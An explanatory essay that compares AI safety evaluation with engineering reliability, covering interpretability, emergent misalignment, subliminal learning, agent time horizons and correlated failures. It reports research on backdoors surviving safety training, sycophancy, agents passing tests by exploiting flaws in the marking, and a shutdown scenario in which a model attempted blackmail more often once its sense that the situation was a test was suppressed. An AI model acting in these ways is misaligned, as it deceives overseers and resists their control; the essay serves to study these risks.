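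For some other safety properties, even the direction of the trend with model size varies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, averaging 1.94 against 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic, averaging 1.46 against 1.53. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports no consistent scaling law for safety and finds that larger models were more vulnerable to attack in most open model families. In *aiXamine* (2026), overall scores rose almost linearly with size up to about 4 billion parameters, but fine-tuning mattered more than size. If that is right, a small model is a poor stand-in for a large one unless its developers have fine-tuned it in the same way.

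*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) argues that small models will tend to make safety problems look easier than they are. Canale measures the effort needed to reduce a given risk to a fixed level, and supposes that it grows as a power of model size N. If the total effort is a sum of several such powers, the slow-growing terms dominate in small models and the fast-growing terms dominate in larger ones. For example, if the effort is 10N^0.5 + 0.1N^1.5, with N in billions of parameters, it grows from about 10 to about 35 between 1 and 10 billion parameters. A power law fitted to those two points predicts an effort of about 410 at 1,000 billion, but the formula gives about 3,500.

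Canale tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, after publishing his plan. The computation needed to correct risky attitudes that the models expressed grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters, so a 144-fold increase in size required about 11 times as much computation. The growth was steeper among the larger models, as his argument predicts, which makes the overall result less reassuring than it first appears. His results for sycophancy were inconclusive. Someone who knew the trigger could easily remove a planted backdoor, but the backdoor survived ordinary safety training at four of the five sizes. The study is one researcher's preprint, with simplified tests and a single training method for each risk, so the exponents may not hold elsewhere.

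Developers can't yet correct small-model results for size the way naval engineers correct ship-model results for friction, but they could still test the finished model, as naval engineers test finished ships. They would write down predictions based on the small models, measure the finished large model, and keep a record of the errors.

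## Can a trained network be analysed part by part?

Researchers can analyse a trained network part by part only to a limited extent. They can trace how a language model reaches some of its answers and show that particular parts matter. But the network's functions are spread across so many parts that nobody can yet check each part separately and combine the results, as engineers do for a steel tank.

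### What locality gives an engineer

Each small region of steel pushes and pulls only on the regions that touch it, so an engineer who knows the forces on the surface of one part can analyse that part alone. The stress calculation for the example tank worked this way, dividing the tank in half and considering only the forces across the cut.

In 1855 the French engineer Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant published a further simplification. Suppose a machine pulls on the end of a long steel strip, first through a clamp across the full width and then, with the same total force, through a single pin. The stresses near that end are very different in the two cases. Saint-Venant's principle is that the difference becomes very small far from the end if the two loads have the same total force and turning effect. In a flat strip, it falls to roughly 1 or 2 percent over a distance equal to the strip's width.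 The difference can persist much further in some thin-walled beams and fibre-reinforced materials, so engineers have to know when they can rely on the principle.

Locality also lets engineers reason about failures. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. Suppose the tank bursts if the pressure rises too high and the relief valve sticks, or if a corroded wall gives way at normal pressure. If the chances are 1 in 100 a year for high pressure, 1 in 1,000 for a stuck valve and 1 in a million a year for the wall, and the failures are independent, the chance of a burst is about

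0.01 × 0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011 a year.

An engineer who fits a valve that is ten times more reliable can change one number in this sum and get 0.000002. Failure modes and effects analysis works in the other direction. It lists the ways each part can fail and traces what each failure would do to the whole. Both methods need parts whose jobs stay the same when something else in the system changes. Software engineers try to create such parts by dividing programs into modules.

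A typical layer of a trained network has no equivalent of physical neighbours, because each output can depend on every input. A layer that turns 10,000 numbers into 10,000 others does this through 100 million parameters, one for each pair of input and output.

### How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". In language models, a neuron (one of the numbers that a layer computes) rarely seems to represent just one feature. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes it harder to analyse a network neuron by neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation for these mixed responses and demonstrated it in very small networks.

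They treat each feature as a direction. Feature i has its own list of numbers wᵢ, which we can take to have length 1, and the layer adds these lists together in proportion to how strongly each feature is present:

h = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ,

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i. A later layer can measure feature j by multiplying h by wⱼ entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives

wⱼ · h = xⱼ + Σ xᵢ cos θᵢⱼ.

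The sum runs over all the other features, and θᵢⱼ is the angle between the directions of features i and j. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, every cosine is zero and the measurement is exact. But a layer with n dimensions has room for only n such directions. In superposition, a layer stores more than n features, so their directions overlap and each measurement picks up some interference from other features.

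Suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so if only the first feature is present, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks apply a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both present, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its true strength. If all three are present, they cancel and every measurement is zero.

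This arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each is present 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, then when one is present there is about a 2 percent chance that another is too. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also describes regular polygons in small networks of this type.

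In a large layer, the interference between any two features can be much smaller. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. Tens of billions of directions can fit into 10,000 dimensions without any two overlapping by more than 0.1. Interference from many features adds up slowly because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. The total is typically about 0.1 with 100 other features present at strength 1, and about 0.5 with 2,500.

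A layer can therefore hold a huge number of features, but almost all of them interfere slightly with one another, so an engineer who adjusts one feature also slightly disturbs the measurements of nearly all the others. The largest errors come when features that seldom occur together do so, and testers are unlikely to have tried those combinations. Interference may also help explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in small networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, changing the amount of superposition changed how vulnerable the network was, and changing the network's vulnerability also changed the amount of superposition.

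Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. The idea has still been influential, and much of the later work on language models is an attempt to recover separate features from the overlap.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If a network stored each fact in its own place, developers could correct a false one without changing anything else. In 2022 Meng and colleagues reported that they had located individual facts inside language models and changed them by editing the parameters there. Other researchers had identified "knowledge neurons" and tested them by raising or lowering their activity and seeing whether the model expressed the fact more or less often.

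*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenged this kind of check. In a direct comparison, it found that the place where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to where editing worked best. A successful edit doesn't show that the chosen place was necessary or the best one to edit. Cutting a lamp's cord at any point turns it off but reveals very little about where the light comes from. Editing a fact can still be useful, but a safety case can't treat a successful edit as proof that the fact was a separate part and that the edit replaced it.

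### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning gives a more direct test of locality, because developers can train a model on one task and check whether its behaviour on others changes. Betley and colleagues reported a case in 2025, emergent misalignment, in which the effects spread far beyond the task. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of insecure with secure code suggests that this spread depends on the content of the examples, not on fine-tuning alone.

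Training data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data. The share of its answers to the test questions that counted as misaligned rose from zero to 40.7 percent. Its score on a separate test of honesty fell from 56 to 46 percent.

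The researchers then tried to reverse the damage by steering the model with a direction for honesty they had extracted from the original version. This raised the honesty score to 79 percent with one steering method and 75 percent with another, well above where it had started, but 24 and 21 percent of the answers, respectively, were still misaligned. The direction still had roughly the same effect after fine-tuning, which is some evidence for stable parts. But the loss of honesty evidently wasn't the only problem, since restoring it left many answers misaligned.

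Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined why the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread. They compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and found that the changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test prompts. Training on one subject had apparently shifted something that the network also used for others. Some test questions were affected more than others, and the network's activity on them before fine-tuning helped to predict which ones it would later answer badly. This is encouraging, because a developer might be able to predict where to look for problems.

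Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task without the broad harm. They found no convincing case of better alignment without higher training loss. Schreiber and Goldstein had more success by stopping training early, but their models had usually learned slightly less of the task by then.

In subliminal learning, a model learns something that its training data don't appear to contain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and had it continue number sequences like 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the preference and named cats when asked about its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably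 in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model.

An inspector who read those training examples one by one would find nothing about cats to remove. It is unclear how general the problem is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for the GPT models, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the effect in those models.

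### Tracing the steps behind one answer

None of this rules out local structure that is hard to see in the raw neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to reveal it by building a "replacement model". They kept the attention operations and replaced the other main component of each layer with a much larger set of artificial features. They trained these features to reproduce that component's output while keeping nearly all of them inactive at any moment. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, they used up to 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token. Researchers can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

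A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the answer "Austin". The Dallas features also favoured "Austin" directly. To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. This is evidence of locality, because one step changed with little effect on the step beside it.

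The method accounts for only part of what the model computes. The replacement features for Claude 3.5 Haiku left a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. For a smaller 18-layer model the error was 11.5 percent, and the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. That rate may be different on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a single prompt, researchers add the missing amounts back in as unexplained terms so that the outputs match exactly. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

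Some of the gaps matter for safety. When the model refused a scrambled-spelling request for malicious code, almost everything on the scrambled words was an unexplained term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had prompted the refusal. The method also takes the attention patterns as given. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the researchers could see that the model answered "B" because of a feature on the correct option, but not how it had picked out 1945.

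By Saint-Venant's principle, a mistake about how a load is spread over the end of a steel beam matters less with distance. Errors in the replacement model instead grow from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar (a cosine of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

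An engineer would also want a single wiring diagram that holds for every input, and the results here are even weaker. The connections between features, considered independently of any prompt, are mostly hard to interpret, partly because of interference. Ameisen and colleagues had some success with narrow subjects such as adding two numbers. A failure analysis would need the same part to do the job each time, but when the researchers looked for a feature that made the model produce the word "during", no single feature was active across all twelve of their test prompts.

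### Networks trained to have few connections

Developers could instead train the network to have separable parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced more and more of the parameters to zero during training, so that each neuron ended up with only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

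For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else in the network held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in ordinary networks with the same loss. In one model, the quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected that a quotation had opened, another recorded whether the mark was single or double, and an attention operation carried that information to the end of the text. The main components had only 41 connections in the whole network, including those 9. Removing only the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

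Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict how the model would behave on inputs that nobody had tried. The model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averaged a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checked whether the average was high enough. This average shrinks as the text gets longer: two open brackets give 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues reasoned that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with the whole network running. They could also make it err by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed on long lists too. This is the closest any of these methods comes to σ = pr/t, because the researchers used their understanding of the mechanism to predict where behaviour would change before they tested it.

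*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But a single parameter can still take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model or fully explain one. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Six components of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, which makes it much less self-contained than the circuit for quotation marks.

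Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at each layer, and focusing on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. In a first trial on the quotation-mark task, changing the relevant signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to produce the other mark. Such evidence might be useful in a safety case, but nobody has shown that the method works for anything as complicated as deception.

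### A shared workspace

The computation that matters most for reasoning might be concentrated in one part of a network, even if much of the rest is spread out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, presents evidence of this in several Claude models. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated which direction in the layers' running total makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over 1,000 prompts. They then checked which of these directions were active while the model worked.

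When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

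About 25 of these directions were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the network's internal activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. Yet when the researchers suppressed up to ten of the most active directions at each token, in the heaviest version of one test, the model's accuracy on questions that required an intermediate step dropped to near zero. It could still answer ordinary multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

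A small workspace helps a safety analyst by narrowing down where to look, but its effects reach well beyond neighbouring parts. A single swap of "France" for "China" could change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent together, and the network's later layers amplified workspace directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. A fault in the workspace could therefore affect almost anything the model does. Most of the network's activity lies outside the workspace, and the researchers offer no evidence that this activity is divided into modules with separate functions.

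One of their tests used a fictional office in which the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed 28 directions for tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model now said the situation was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. It still refrained in most runs, but its restraint had partly depended on signs that the situation wasn't real. Nobody would have listed those signs as a component of the model's restraint.

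Some tasks bypass the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They note that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the workspace, so an analyst who finds nothing suspicious in it can't rule out such behaviour.

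## Do trained networks degrade gradually or fail without warning?

A trained network does not wear out, and it can fail on its next input without a warning sign like a thinning wall or a growing crack. A stored copy of the parameters will produce the same scores in ten years, apart from rounding differences. Failures come when people enter new kinds of text, a task runs longer, or the provider replaces the model. Success rates do fall fairly smoothly as tasks get longer, and several researchers have described this with the mathematics used for ageing machines.

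### How steel gives notice

Engineers describe ageing with the hazard rate, the chance that something fails in the next unit of time, given that it has survived so far. A common formula, named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull, is

h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1),

where t is age, s sets the time scale and k is called the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and an old part is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. If k is below 1, the hazard falls with age, and if k is above 1, it rises. With k = 3, a part faces four times the hazard at ten years that it faced at five. Many products go through all of this in turn, which gives a graph shaped like a bathtub. Badly made units fail early, the survivors have a long quiet period, and then wear sets in.

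The bathtub curve describes a whole population of parts. To judge one tank, an inspector needs something to measure, such as a crack. A crack of length a grows slightly each time the load rises and falls, and the Paris law gives its growth per load cycle:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, where ΔK = YΔσ√(πa).

N is the number of cycles, Δσ is the swing in stress, Y depends on the shape of the part, and C and m are constants that engineers measure for each material. For many steels m is about 3, so doubling the swing in stress makes the crack grow about eight times as fast.

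Longer cracks also grow faster. Suppose inspectors can find a crack once it reaches 2 mm, and the part breaks when the crack reaches 50 mm. With m = 3 and a constant Y, the crack takes half of the time between detectability and failure to grow from 2 to 5.6 mm, and only the last quarter to grow from 12.5 to 50 mm. If the whole process takes 12 years, engineers inspect at least every six, so that inspectors get two chances to catch the crack. If each inspection misses it 10 percent of the time and the misses are independent, both miss it 1 percent of the time. The chance is higher if the crack is in a weld that is hard to inspect, because inspectors who miss it once will probably miss it again.

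Engineers also try to make sure a vessel leaks before it breaks. In the example tank, a crack that spreads evenly from the inner surface would be about 20 mm long when it came through the 10 mm wall. In fairly tough steel at a stress of 45 MPa, it would have to be roughly 30 cm long before it could spread without any increase in stress. The owner would hear air escaping, or see the pressure drop, long before that.

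Brittle fracture is the exception. Some steels lose most of their toughness in the cold, and a small crack can then spread through them quickly. In January 1943 the new tanker Schenectady broke almost in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon, in calm water. Engineers can measure how a steel's toughness changes with temperature, so they now choose a steel that stays tough at the lowest temperature it will face.

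### New inputs and replaced models

A trained network's parameters don't change, so inspecting them every year would reveal nothing new. But test results can still go out of date. In January 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, re-measured 14 of the 33 models it had tested before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available. METR had also changed the conventional program that runs the agents. When it compared five models on the same tasks using both programs, two scored significantly higher with the old one.

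Developers have less control over a model's inputs than over its program. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs they used to train or test the model and the inputs it receives in use. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared image models on familiar and unfamiliar data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Reassuringly, models that were more accurate on the familiar data were also more accurate on the unfamiliar data, and the relationship was close to a straight line across different designs, amounts of training data and training times. For example, if models that scored 80 and 90 percent on the familiar images scored 60 and 75 percent on the unfamiliar ones, a developer could expect a model that scored 85 percent on the familiar images to score in the high 60s on the unfamiliar ones.

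This regularity helps predict how far accuracy will fall, but it doesn't prevent the fall, and someone has to find the line for each new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) makes that easier by using how often pairs of networks agree, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. But Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially altered images and for slides of human tissue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that the models that do best in the old setting do worst in the new one.

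Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of image classifier almost always becomes highly confident when an input is scaled up so far that it no longer resembles the training data. Its confidence therefore gives no warning that the input is unfamiliar. These networks are built from straight-line pieces. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays within one piece, where every label's score changes in a straight line, and the gap between the top two scores normally keeps growing. With two labels, a gap of 1 gives the leading label a probability of 73 percent, a gap of 5 gives 99.3 percent, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent.

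*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence can't grow without limit in practice, because real images have limited brightness. Hein and colleagues also reduced the problem considerably by training networks to be unsure about inputs far from their data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds a "none of these" label that scores highest far from the data. The proof doesn't carry over directly to language models, because their inputs are words, which can't be scaled up.

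Some of the clearest recent evidence on how language models perform in new settings comes from METR's time horizon, the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR mostly uses software and research tasks. When it applied the method to other areas, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require viewing and operating a computer screen (METR, 2026). A model with a two-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of only one to three minutes on screen tasks. Agents also do worse on "messier" tasks, and their results on software work drop substantially when people judge the whole product instead of running an automatic test.

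### A half-life for AI agents

To measure a time horizon, METR runs a model several times on each task and fits a falling curve to its success rate against the time that people needed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for the shape of that curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its chance of success is then

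success = 0.5^(t/T),

where t is the length of the task and T is the 50 percent horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent that has a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

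The formula also predicts the horizon for any other success rate. For 80 percent it gives

t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322T.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, this predicts 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from the same company, fit the formula much less well. METR estimated its 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured figure was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the 50 percent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and even at the bottom of that range the formula predicts 35 minutes. On METR's enlarged task set, the 50 percent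 horizon rose to 320 minutes, which raises the prediction to 103 minutes. A METR researcher later gave 42 minutes as the 80 percent figure, apparently for the same model.

### Three explanations for the gap

The hazard might fall as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, which changes the formula to 0.5^((t/T)^k). The shape parameter k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the predicted 80 percent horizon for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to 44, and k = 0.48 would match the measured 27. A falling hazard would suggest that an agent that gets through the start of a task has probably understood it. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this and gave up the constant hazard.

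But the same pattern can appear if every task has a constant hazard and some tasks are harder than others, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half the tasks and one hour on the other half. Averaged over both kinds, its success rate is 50 percent on tasks of about 3.2 hours and 80 percent on tasks of 41 minutes. The constant-hazard formula with a half-life of 3.2 hours would put the 80 percent horizon at just over an hour. The hazard seems to fall with length only because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind.

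METR's data show that tasks differ in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated runs across 26 models. For 83 percent of the model-task pairs, every run had the same result, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. They also found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were about as hard for the models as tasks taking 30 minutes, so in that range, at least, human time does little to predict when a model will fail.

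The gap may also come partly from the curve METR fits. It has only two parameters, so results at one end affect the estimate at the other. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and each such failure makes the whole curve flatter. METR (2026) demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. The model's 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

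Estimates of the 80 percent horizon therefore depend heavily on the method. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) modelled the differences between tasks of the same length. It estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but 0.8 minutes for tasks chosen at random. METR researchers disputed the low figure in the comments, and one of them had built a similar model that put the 80 percent horizons of recent systems at about twice METR's own estimates.

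The estimates differ far more at the success rates that a safety case might need. If the 50 percent horizon is 289 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99 percent horizon of about 4 minutes. A curve of METR's type that passes through both of the original Opus 4.5 figures gives 7 seconds, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives 2.5 seconds. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, which would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 in 100 of them broken or wrongly marked. METR also has too few long tasks, and since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

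### Whether errors build up

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used the repeated runs to study the hazard within a task. Two runs of a one-hour task cover the first hour twice, while one run of a two-hour task covers the first and second hours once each. If the hazard is constant, the agent should complete both one-hour runs as often as it completes the two-hour run. If the hazard falls, it should complete the two-hour run more often. The comparison still works when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

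Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls. For the typical leading model on METR's original tasks, two runs of a 60-minute task both succeeded about as often as one run of a 79-minute task, which suggests that the chance of failure grows more than proportionally with task length. The result held for all five leading models when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. This check matters because runs launched together might fail together from a shared technical fault, which would create the same pattern.

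The evidence for a rising hazard was weaker on METR's enlarged task set. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the data no longer ruled out a constant or falling hazard for any of the ten leading models. The work is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao then checked. Even a firm result could mean either that models become more likely to fail as they work or that longer tasks are harder per minute. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the same task at several lengths.

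Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, came closer to such an experiment. They gave models simple artificial tasks along with the plan and knowledge needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models were more likely to make a mistake when their context already contained their own mistakes. Models that reasoned at length before answering were much less affected by this. Even a small decline in accuracy per step greatly lowers the chance of finishing a long task. If accuracy stays at 99 percent, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time. If it falls steadily from 99 to 97 percent, the task succeeds about 13 percent of the time.

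This is the closest a trained network comes to wearing out, but the damage is in the text and disappears when someone starts a new session. It is also unclear how much these artificial tasks resemble ordinary work, where an agent can run its code, see an error and fix it.

Errors can also become less consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

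If the right answer is 100 and a model always answers 110, the bias is 10, the variance is zero and the squared error is 100. If it answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, the bias is zero and the variance is 100. The share of the squared error that comes from variance is a measure of incoherence. In the paper's experiments, this share rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting, so their failures looked more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The effect of model size varied between experiments.

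### Which warnings an operator can use

An operator can detect variance by running the same task several times. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the operator can check them before acting on any. Repeated runs don't reveal bias, because they all make the same mistake.

METR's figures for GPT-5 give a rough idea of how many failures an operator would miss by looking only for tasks where some runs succeed and others fail. If the agent fails half the time on those tasks, they account for one-third of all its failures. The other two-thirds occur on tasks where every run fails, and the operator would notice something wrong there only if the failed runs differed from one another or a separate check caught them.

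Such checks work like scheduled inspections. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time, and an operator divides the task into five equal parts. Under a constant hazard, the agent completes each part 87 percent of the time. If the operator checks each part perfectly and allows one fresh attempt after a failure, the chance of completing the whole task rises to 92 percent. But that figure assumes the second attempt is independent of the first. On a part where the agent always fails, the second attempt would fail too, just as two inspections can miss the same crack in a weld that is hard to inspect.

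The check may also be unreliable. A program marks each result on METR's tasks, but METR's staff still have to look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the marking. They search with keywords and language models, and then several people review the results. Most real work has no marking program. An operator can still compare new inputs with those used in testing. They can also repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model or someone changes the software around it, which is a better reason to retest than the passing of a year.

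## Do copies of a model, or different models, fail independently?

Copies of one language model tend to fail on the same inputs, and models from different companies also share failures more often than they would by chance. Comparing several models' answers still catches some mistakes. But an engineer who multiplies the models' failure probabilities, as the *Fault Tree Handbook* does for the pressure switch and the timer, will usually get far too low a probability that the models all fail together.

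### The beta-factor model

Suppose a chemical plant has two shutdown channels, either of which can stop the process alone, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on the same demand once in a million. To allow for common-cause failures, reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both channels at once. If p is the chance that one channel fails, then

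P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is about 0.0000008. Both channels therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often as they would if they failed independently. Making each channel ten times more reliable would make joint failure only about ten times rarer, whereas with independent failures it would be 100 times rarer. A third channel would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too. To make joint failure much rarer, the engineer has to lower β, for example by buying the channels from different makers and running their cables through different rooms.

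Engineers can estimate β from the failure records of similar equipment. They don't need records for two copies of an ordinary program that receive the same input. A design fault in one copy is also in the other, so β is 1 and the second copy adds no protection. Littlewood and Strigini point out that standard redundancy calculations work for failures caused by wear but ignore design faults. For copies of a language model, β may be below 1, because sampling can give them different answers.

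### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers hoped to avoid shared design faults by having several teams write the same program separately. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically why the versions can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, which measures how difficult that input is. The average of θ over all inputs, E[θ], is the chance that one version fails on a random input. If two teams work separately, both of their versions fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

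P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where the last step follows from the definition of variance. Multiplying the failure probabilities gives only (E[θ])². Since a variance is never negative, this is too low unless every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are difficult, that each difficult input causes half of all versions to fail, and that no version fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. Two versions both fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, or 1 input in 400. That is 100 times the rate of 1 in 40,000 they would have if they failed independently.

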